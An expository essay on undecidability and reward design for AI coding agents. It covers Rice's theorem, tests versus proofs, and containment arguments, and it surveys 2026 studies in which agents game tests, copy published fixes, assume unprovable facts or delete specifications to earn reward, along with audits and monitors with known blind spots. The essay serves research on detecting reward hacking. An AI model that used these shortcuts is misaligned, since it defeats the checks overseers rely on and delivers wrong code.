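| One stack | Retrace a path through a maze | Decidable, cost unclear | Decidable in cubic time | Varricchione and colleagues; Jančar; Majumdar |
| Two counters | Simulate a program | Undecidable | Undecidable | Bester and colleagues |
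| Min-plus weights, deterministic | Choose numbers that add up to m | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Almagor, Boker and Kupferman |
| Min-plus weights, nondeterministic | Pairs of bolts and nuts | Undecidable | Undecidable | Almagor, Boker and Kupferman |
| Rational weights, added and multiplied | Water tank | Polynomial time | Undecidable | Kiefer and colleagues |
| Polynomials over the integers | Three cubes | Decidable | Undecidable | Matiyasevich |
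| Polynomials over the real numbers | 1 − x² − (xy − 1)² | Decidable | Decidable | Tarski |
| The same with sine and absolute value | Three cubes with sine terms | Undecidable | Undecidable | Richardson |
| Programs whose loops have a fixed number of rounds | Step-limited halting test | Undecidable | Undecidable | Matos |

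## Rewarding an agent for writing correct programs

In the reward languages above, reward programs took a list of labels or numbers as input. When an agent writes software, its action is a program, so the reward program has to evaluate another program. The designer usually wants the reward to be 1 if the submitted code meets its specification on every input, and 0 otherwise. A specification is a condition on inputs and outputs, such as "the output contains the same numbers as the input, in increasing order".

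Whether code meets a specification depends only on what the code computes. By Rice's theorem, if some programs meet the specification and others don't, no reward program that always halts can reward every correct submission and no incorrect ones.

### Every correctness reward makes mistakes

For any such reward, we can write a submission that it judges wrongly. Let the task be to return 0 for every whole number n, and let `reward` be any always-halting program that outputs 1 to pay and 0 to refuse:

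```
def submission(n):
    # my_text holds the text of this program
    return reward(my_text)
```

If `reward` accepts this submission, the submission returns 1 everywhere and is incorrect. If `reward` rejects it, the submission returns 0 everywhere and is correct. The submission halts because `reward` does, so banning programs that hang doesn't help. For other tasks, the submission can run an incorrect program when `reward` accepts it and a correct one when `reward` rejects it.

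A designer could add this submission to a list of exceptions, but the new reward program would make another mistake. No finite list can correct every mistake, so every such reward program makes infinitely many.

Choosing tests at random doesn't help either. Suppose a reward program tossed coins to pick its tests, always halted, and judged every submission correctly with probability above 1/2. Another program could then try every possible sequence of tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would be an exact reward, which Rice's theorem rules out.

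The designer can still choose which kind of mistake to allow. The lecture notes *Static Program Analysis* explain that code analysis tools usually give "one-sided" answers, where only "yes" or only "no" is definite. Some tools also have a third answer, "unknown". A reward program has to turn "unknown" into a number, so it will sometimes reward incorrect code or withhold reward from correct code.

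### Tests and proofs

Unit tests run the submission on chosen inputs and check the outputs. If the checks are right and the time limit is long enough, correct code always passes, so the only possible mistake is to reward incorrect code. In the "return 0" task, tests on inputs 0 to 99 would reward a program that returns 0 on those inputs and 1 from input 100 onwards.

Researchers in the 1970s looked for a rule that would show when a set of tests is thorough enough, or adequate. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) describes two requirements that John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proposed for such a rule. It is reliable if a program that passes one adequate test set passes all of them, and valid if every incorrect program fails at least one adequate test set. Under a rule with both properties, passing a single adequate set would prove a program correct, so a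 reward program could find such a set, run it and reward all and only the correct submissions. Rice's theorem rules this out. Zhu and colleagues credit a 1976 paper by Howden with the result that no computable rule can have both properties.

A team that wants to test its reward program faces a similar limit. Ideally, it would have one generator that can produce every correct submission and nothing else, and another that does the same for incorrect submissions. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) proves that at least one of these generators can't exist. If both existed, the team could decide whether any submission is correct by running them side by side until one of them produced it.

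A proof checker makes the opposite kind of mistake, rejecting correct code that comes without a valid proof. The agent submits code together with a proof that the code meets the specification, and the checker checks each step of the proof. If its rules are sound, it rewards only code that meets the written specification.

Some correct programs have no proof in a given proof system. In the "return 0" task, the submission `return halted_by(n)` is correct exactly when the machine M runs forever. If every correct program had a proof, a search through all proofs would eventually confirm that M runs forever whenever it does, and no algorithm can do that for every M.

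This limit matters less for an agent that can choose which program to submit. A perfect judge would have to handle every program, but the agent needs only one provably correct program per task. If the task is to always return 0, the agent can submit `return 0`, which is trivial to prove correct.

Finding even one proof can take work. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and programmers help the verifier by adding loop invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a loop. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the sum from 1 to n as an example. In Python style, the loop could be:

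```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    i = i + 1
    total = total + i
```

The specification says that total = n(n + 1)/2 at the end, for n ≥ 0. Suitable invariants are total = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n. The verifier checks three things:

1. The invariants hold before the loop, when i and total are both 0.
2. Each round preserves them. The total grows by i + 1, and i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2.
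3. When the loop ends, i is no longer below n, so i = n and the specification follows.

Without sufficiently strong invariants, the verifier can refuse a correct program.

### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measures how rewarding wrong code affects training. The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on 250 tasks under two different rewards, one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the added ones. Everything else was the same, with five random seeds and 400 training steps for each reward. Zhang registered the main comparison in advance, along with the largest difference that would count as harmless.

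About 15% of the solutions that earned a reward under the original tests failed the extra tests. An audit of all 2,821 such solutions found that an estimated 47.57% were wrong, with a 95% interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow. The estimate was initially 68.84% and fell as Zhang identified more of these faults.

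A quick check before training predicted which tasks would more often reward incorrect programs. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and flagged the tasks where some solutions passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded solutions on flagged tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

The incorrect rewards did little measurable harm to the model's ability. Training on the original tests produced 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the pass rate on held-out tasks was only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit for that difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set.

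The model doesn't seem to have learned new kinds of errors. Untrained models already produced most of the characteristic wrong outputs, and the share of rewards given in error didn't grow, even in 800-step runs with two other small models.

The reward sometimes favored incorrect programs. The training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing solution, every passing solution failed the extra tests, so any reinforcement went to incorrect solutions. The models were small and the tasks short, so these results are a poor guide to stronger agents working in large code repositories.

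### Agents that exploit the tests

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write patches that passed the tests without resolving the issue, using 49 real bug reports and feature requests from SWE-bench Verified. A patch counted as a successful attack if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the project's own fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

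Those rates probably overstate the risk in training, because the attackers could see part of the project's fix. Without access to that part, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. Some of the patches may also be valid alternatives to the project's fix. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers the 57.8% to 21.8%.

Wrong patches also get into real training data. Rajan examined 873 patches that differed from the reference fix but had passed their tests and been selected to train an open coding agent. A reviewing model classified 6.9% as wrong. One of these checked for the random seeds that the test used and returned answers from a table.

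Adding tests isn't a simple remedy, because the new tests can reject correct programs. When Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block the attacks, 61.9% of the tests that produced a verdict rejected the project's own fix. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit which found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team traces some of these errors to how people build the tasks. The team's pipeline takes a merged code change and requires tests that fail before the change and pass after it. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions, and some tests expected the original author's typos in the output. The team used a language-model judge to filter out such tasks. Training on the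 remaining tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

The Qwen Team's agents also found shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. Attempts that retrieved solution material passed 72.34% of the time, compared with 59.99% for all attempts. The team then added a monitor that checks the record of each attempt and penalises known shortcuts. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These figures rely on the same monitor to identify shortcuts, so they miss any it doesn't recognise.

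### Training against the Dafny verifier

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to write programs together with their proofs. The model receives a fixed specification and has up to 20 turns to run the verifier and revise its work. A verifier call that exceeds its time limit counts as a failure, so the reward computation always halts.

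A 35-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench tasks that the team kept out of training. The team used the same 124 tasks to pick the best version of the model, so the final figure is probably a little high.

Much of the gain came from partial credit. With a reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 otherwise, the rate reached only 71.0%. If every attempt at a task fails, such a reward gives them all the same score, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The full reward instead uses the verifier's list of proof obligations, the separate conditions that a program has to satisfy:

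score = Ω − 1 · [audit failed] − 3 · [assumption used instead of a proof] + 2 · [verified and audit passed].

Ω is the weighted share of obligations that the submission proves, between 0 and 1. Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The team fixes the list of obligations in advance, so the model can't raise Ω by adding easy ones.

The audit is necessary because the verifier checks whatever specification the submission contains. In one attempt, the model submitted an essentially empty program, and the verifier accepted it because there was nothing left to prove. The audit found that the specification was missing, and the score was 0.4 − 1 = −0.6.

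Another task was impossible because it required a whole number z with x < z² < y whenever y − x > 2, and no square lies strictly between 4 and 8. The model added an instruction for Dafny to assume the missing fact, and the verifier reported success. The audit changed the score from 3 to −3.

The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches the code for ways of skipping a proof. Both checks examine the program's text, so they are decidable. The search can catch only the constructs on its list of forbidden ones, as Ma, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Early in training, between 10% and 45% of DafnyBench submissions failed the audit, depending on the model's size. The largest model's failure rate later fell to nearly zero.

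### Failures that an exact reward would not prevent

Suppose a device could always determine whether a program meets a written specification. It would remove some of these failures but not others:

| Failure | With the device |
|---|---|
| The reward refuses correct code because an invariant is missing | Disappears |
| The reward misjudges a submission that runs the reward on its own text | Disappears |
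| Wrong code passes three tests, and the task has no other specification | Remains, because the code does pass the three tests |
| The tests require something that the instructions leave out | Remains |
| The agent copies the published fix | Remains, because the copied code may be correct |
| The agent deletes the specification | Remains, because any program meets an empty specification |

Most of the failures in the 2026 studies belong to the last four rows. Every wrong solution that Zhang counted had failed an ordinary test, so adding more tests was enough to expose it. This is partly a selection effect, since researchers can count only the mistakes that some check reveals. The same data could also contain incorrect rewards that no practical test would expose.

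If a specification is incomplete, a wrong program can pass a proof as well as tests. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list is provably correct. Ma, Zhang and colleagues found a related gap when they used their model to repair real Python projects. The model had to write a patch and prove the correctness of a separate program that captured the required behaviour. The verifier checked that program but not the patch. After training, the proof succeeded in up to 89.9% of attempts, but the patch passed the project's tests in at most 72.5%.

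Rice's theorem rules out an exact reward for arbitrary programs. The Qwen Team cites it in support of its view that a perfect verifier is unrealistic and that reward functions have to keep changing as agents improve. But the theorem applies equally to weak and strong agents, so it doesn't imply that a fixed reward gets worse as agents improve. The evidence for that decline comes from experiments, such as the higher success rate of Rajan's stronger attacker. A sound proof checker with a fixed specification never rewards code that violates the specification, however capable the agent is.

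## What undecidability says about one particular reward function

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that can correctly decide, for every reward program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. Someone may still be able to prove that a particular reward program has the property, and a proof checker can then verify the proof.

A yes-or-no question about a single program is always decidable in the technical sense. For example, the question of whether a given program's reward ever exceeds 10 has a fixed answer, so either `print("yes")` or `print("no")` answers it correctly. We may not know which, but as *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) points out, a problem counts as decidable if a suitable machine exists, whether or not anyone can construct it.

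Only an infinite set of questions can be undecidable, such as the same question asked about every program or about every input to one program. For a single question about a single program, at worst nobody has found a proof of the answer, or the answer can't be proved from the accepted axioms.

### A bound proved by hand

The following program reads the labels so far and keeps a score that rises with deliveries and falls with spills:

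```
def reward(history):
    score = 0
    for event in history:
        if event == "delivery":
            score = (score + 10) / 2
        elif event == "spill":
            score = score / 2
        elif event == "reset":
            score = 0
    return score
```

With exact fractions, the first three deliveries give rewards of 5, 7.5 and 8.75. A checker can't try every history, because there are infinitely many. Nor can anyone replace the program with a reward machine, because the score can take infinitely many values. But three lines prove that the reward is always at least 0 and below 10:

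1. The score starts at 0.
2. If the score is at least 0 and below 10, then so are (score + 10)/2, score/2 and 0.
3. So every event keeps the score in that range, however long the history is.

The range is a loop invariant, like the ones that Dafny's verifier needs. One line of algebra also shows that the reward has no maximum. After n deliveries in a row the reward is 10 − 10/2ⁿ, so its supremum is 10, but no history reaches it. For arbitrary programs, the question of whether a maximum exists is Σ2-complete.

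### A bound that ZFC cannot prove

Other programs do resist analysis. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is a standard foundation for modern mathematics. A proof in ZFC is a finite text in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. If ZFC is inconsistent, some such text proves a contradiction. This reward program looks for one:

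```
def reward(n):
    for text in texts_up_to_length(n):
        if proves_contradiction_in_ZFC(text):
            return 1
    return 0
```

The program always halts, because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. If ZFC is consistent, the search never succeeds and the reward is 0 for every n. ZFC can prove this for each n separately by writing out the calculation, but it can't prove the general statement that the reward is 0 for every n.

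The reason is easier to see in a second program, `quiet`, which runs the same search for a different target. It returns 1 if some text of up to n characters is a ZFC proof that `quiet` itself always returns 0, and returns 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose that ZFC has such a proof, with k characters. Then quiet(k) = 1, and ZFC can prove this too by writing out the calculation.
2. ZFC would then prove both that `quiet` always returns 0 and that it once returns 1, so ZFC would be inconsistent.
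3. So if ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof. The search never succeeds and `quiet` always returns 0, but ZFC can't prove it.
4. ZFC is strong enough to carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. If it could also prove its own consistency, it could conclude that `quiet` always returns 0, which is exactly what it can't prove.

So if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is a case of Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It also can't prove that the first program always returns 0, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives an argument like steps 1 to 3 for a Turing machine that stops if it finds a proof that it never stops. Pérez-Acle's program against checking tools has the same design, but it uses the tool instead of a search for proofs.

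This can happen without a loop. *Undecidability, Chaos and Universality in Arithmetic Terms* (2026) starts from a machine that looks for proofs of a contradiction in ZFC of at most k characters, and turns it into a single arithmetic formula. The formula is 0 for every k exactly when ZFC is consistent. So if ZFC is consistent, some pairs of formulas always have equal values, but ZFC can't prove that they do.

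A stronger theory can prove that the first program's reward is always 0. The simplest is ZFC with "ZFC is consistent" as an extra axiom, which makes the proof almost immediate. Set theorists also study axioms about very large infinite sets, some of which imply that ZFC is consistent. But if a stronger theory is consistent and an algorithm can list its axioms, a program that searches for contradictions in that theory always returns 0, and the theory can't prove this.

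A reviewer who accepts a bound on some other reward because ZFC proves it has equally good reason to believe that the contradiction search always returns 0, because both beliefs rely on the consistency of ZFC. If ZFC proved that a reward never exceeds 10, but the reward exceeded 10 in cell 40, then the calculation for that cell could be written out as a ZFC proof that it does, and ZFC would be inconsistent.

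### How small an unprovable example can be

Programs like this don't have to be large. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists explicit Turing machines that ZF can't prove to run forever, provided that ZF is consistent. ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and the two theories can prove the same machines to run forever. The first machine on the list, which Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built in 2016, has 7,910 states and tests a statement about graphs that Harvey Friedman linked to the consistency of a theory stronger than ZFC. By August 2025 the smallest known machine had 432 states, and in October 2026 the record fell to 215. The 215-state machine searches through the proofs of ZF and halts only if it finds a contradiction. If M is this machine and ZF is consistent, the step-limited halting test with `return 11 if halted(c) else 0` gives a reward that never exceeds 10, but ZF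 can't prove that bound.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) proves that a five-state machine with two tape symbols, started on a blank tape, either halts within 47,176,870 steps or runs forever. A reviewer who has a reward built from any such machine M can therefore decide whether the bound holds by computing the reward in cell 47,176,870. That reward is 11 if M has halted by then; otherwise, M never halts. The smallest machine whose halting can't be settled in ZF has between 6 and 215 states.

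A bound can also be hard to prove because it is equivalent to a famous mathematical statement. The same paper mentions a 744-state machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, is false. Proving a bound of 10 on the reward built from that machine therefore means proving the hypothesis.

### Containing a superintelligence

The best-known use of these results in AI safety is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The paper defines the harming problem as deciding whether a program R, run on an input D, will harm humans. Its proof that this is undecidable follows the same pattern as the program that runs `M(w)` and then returns 11, except that the program harms humans instead of returning the reward.

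The theorem is correct, and it concerns all programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate every Turing machine, that its inputs D include all the programs such a machine could run, and that one of its available operations harms humans. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide which inputs lead to harm, even when R is one fixed program. But we still know that this R is unsafe, because it carries out whatever program it receives, including harmful ones.

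Their definition of containment is also demanding. A control strategy has to stop R when there is reason to predict harm and let it run otherwise. The proof rules out a filter that stops every harmful run and no harmless ones, but a filter that also stops some harmless runs can still prevent all harm. The extreme case is a filter that stops every run. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that complete isolation would be possible but would give up the system's benefits.

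They conclude that judging whether a machine is harmful will always have some positive rate of error, even in the best case. This is true for a judge who must give a verdict on every machine, but not necessarily for a designer who builds one machine and proves something about it.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and would take the state of the world as its input. The first reason is weak, because the ten-line delivery program is easy to analyse even though Python is Turing-complete. The second is better, because a proof about harm would need a mathematical description of the world and of harm, which nobody has. This obstacle is serious, but it is unrelated to undecidability.

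Their example of practical difficulty is also out of date. In 2021 they noted that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. The 2025 result settled all of them, although the general problem is still undecidable.

The month after the paper came out, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response objects that the same reasoning would seem to make every program unpredictable, including one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. It compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers can also write code that is easy to verify, and could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

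CSER's logic is right. Its argument concerns particular programs and, in the last two points, programs built to be checked. The reward templates in earlier sections, which clip the output, compute a shaping term from a supplied potential, or restrict what the reward can read, are programs built to be checked. The always-halting designs that Melo and colleagues and Gumbau Mezquita disagree about are too.

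CSER is less convincing when it says that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. That may be true, but a program can be very hard to predict without any such effort. One example is the one-line reward for three cubes that add up to 42. A trained neural network is one particular program, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about it, but the proof may be hard to find because nobody wrote the network to be checked. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences and that this is a potentially great source of risk.

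### Reading another agent's source code

In some thought experiments about rational agents, agent A reads the source code of agent B, works out how B makes decisions, and uses this to cooperate with B or to blackmail it. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, objects that A can't do this, because by Rice's theorem no A can reliably determine a non-trivial property of an arbitrary B. It adds that this holds even if the agents are clones, since an agent can't determine such properties of its own code either.

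The replies make the same distinction as CSER. One points out that a program consisting of `return 0` provably halts. Another mentions Idris and Coq, programming languages with type systems that can guarantee halting. A co-author of the CSER response writes that the argument "proves too much", since it would imply that we can't show any property of any program.

The thought experiments are about one particular B, while the objection is about all programs. B may have good reason to be readable. If it gains from being trusted, its designer can write it in a simple form or attach a proof of how it will behave. The designer can also make B opaque, if B gains from that, by making its decision depend on a search like the one for contradictions in ZFC. Agent A can then refuse to deal with any agent whose code it doesn't understand, which doesn't require a perfect test.

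The claim about clones is wrong for a simpler reason. A can compare the two texts character by character. If they match, B computes the same function as A, even if A can't determine which decision theory they follow. The post also omits the extensionality check. Two agents may reach the same decisions by different methods, so if "uses decision theory X" describes the method, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

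Even in languages that guarantee halting, it is undecidable whether a reward function stays within given bounds or whether two reward functions are equal. These languages help mainly because a programmer can write a checkable proof alongside the program.

### Agents that run programs

CSER's suggestion that an AI needn't run arbitrary programs fits poorly with current AI agents, many of which write and execute code. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models such an agent as a language model connected to a computer that runs the programs it requests. The agent counts as unsafe if it ever requests a program that behaves like one on a list of dangerous programs. No algorithm can decide this for every agent, and for some individual agents, no algorithm can decide it for every input.

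The question becomes decidable if the agent's context, the size of the values it handles and the running time of each program all have fixed limits, and if the definition of danger is itself decidable. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, even for a checker that can read the agent's full description. As with reward programs that have limited memory, this is a worst-case result, and many agents may be much easier to check.

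The paper's title overstates what Franco and Gershenson prove. They acknowledge that the safety of one agent is a single statement that somebody could, in principle, prove. They add that every certification method that makes no false claims fails to certify some safe agent. This matters to a regulator who has to judge whatever agents companies submit. A company that can choose which agent to build needs a method that works for that agent, and it can redesign the agent if the method fails. The theorems concern all agents, or all inputs to one agent, and don't rule out building an agent that can be checked. To do so, the designer has to restrict what the agent can run, which may make it less useful.

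### Teaching the theorem as a limit on safety claims

In *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, Dougherty (2026) proposes that university teachers use Rice's theorem to discuss what software companies can honestly promise. The examples are automated content moderation, automated code review and verifying "aligned" behaviour in AI systems. Dougherty argues that guarantees about such systems "can never be total", and that anyone who deploys one as if its guarantees were total is making a false claim.

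The classroom exercise is more precise than this general statement. After proving the theorem, the teacher asks which current systems are said to do something that, taken literally, would require deciding a non-trivial property of arbitrary programs. A tool that supposedly finds every bug in any code is one example. A proof that a particular reward program never returns more than 10 isn't, because it concerns only that program, and the bound it proves holds for every input. Content moderation is a poor example, because a filter for posts usually judges what a text means to people, while Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute.

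Dougherty's proposal is therefore sound for claims about all programs. Students could improve the exercise by also asking whether the company must accept any program its customers submit or can require a proof with each one.

### Rewards that are hard to analyse but possible to learn

An agent can learn from its reward without proving anything about it. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) studies objectives, which are functions that score each infinite run of states and actions, such as the discounted sum of rewards. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, for any positive ε and δ, finds a policy within ε of the best possible score with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm's computation must stay below a limit that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.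 The algorithm doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has to sample transitions.

Their main theorem is that every computable objective is PAC-learnable. Computable here means that some algorithm can read a run step by step and, for each n, output a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the run's score. The environment must have finitely many states and actions, and the scores must be bounded. The limit on computation can be any function, however fast it grows, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that learning is practical.

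The proof turns an infinite task into a finite one:

1. To approximate the score of a run, the algorithm reads only finitely many of its steps.
2. For a given precision, one number of steps H is enough for all runs. Otherwise there would be arbitrarily long beginnings on which the algorithm still needs to read more. Since each step has only finitely many possibilities, some infinite run would have only such beginnings, and the algorithm would never finish on it.
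3. The learner can find H by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on, running the algorithm on every possible beginning of that length until it never needs to read further.
4. The learner then treats each history of up to H steps as a state, gives the approximate score as a reward at the end, and applies a known learning method for tasks of fixed length.

Reward machines meet the condition because their rewards are bounded and discounting makes late rewards negligible. In the key-and-door task at γ = 0.9, all rewards after the first 66 steps add less than 0.01 to the return. With three cells and two actions, the general construction allows for up to 6⁶⁶ histories of that length, or about 2 × 10⁵¹, but the product MDP has only six states.

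The theorem also covers rewards whose bounds ZF can't prove. Let the environment have a single state, and let the reward at step n be 1 if the 215-state machine has halted within n steps, and 0 otherwise. To find the return to within 0.01, a learner has to simulate the machine for 66 steps, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Proving that the reward is always 0 would mean proving that ZF is consistent. The learner needs only finitely many values because it can tolerate a small error, but the proof has to establish the exact reward at infinitely many steps.

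The theorem requires a computable score for the whole run, which computable rewards don't guarantee. Suppose an agent selects program number e by pressing button A e times and then button B. From then on, the reward is 0 except at the step when program e halts, if it ever does. At that step the reward is γ⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of steps so far. Discounting turns γ⁻ⁿ into 1, so the return is 1 if program e halts and 0 if it doesn't. Each reward is easy to compute, but an algorithm that approximated the return to within 1/4 would solve the halting problem. Clipping the reward to a known bound prevents this, because we can then calculate how many steps are needed to approximate the return.

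Yang and colleagues show that their condition isn't necessary for learning. They give a score of 0 to one infinite sequence, abaabaaab…, with ever-longer blocks of a's, and a score of 1 to every other sequence. Any finite beginning of that sequence could still continue differently, so an algorithm could never safely give it a score near 0, and the objective isn't computable. But in a finite environment, a policy that looks only at the current state has no chance of producing that sequence, so every such policy is optimal and learning is trivial.

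An objective can also be easy to analyse but impossible to learn with such guarantees. In an earlier paper, the same three researchers proved this for many objectives in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about infinite runs such as "the agent eventually reaches the goal". Suppose going left leads to the goal with probability p, going right leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. Always going left eventually reaches the goal with certainty, while always going right never reaches it. An algorithm given the probabilities can work this out, but a learner has to discover it by trial and error. If p is one in a billion, a million attempts will almost certainly show no difference between left and right. Since p can be as small as we like, no number of attempts fixed in advance is always enough.
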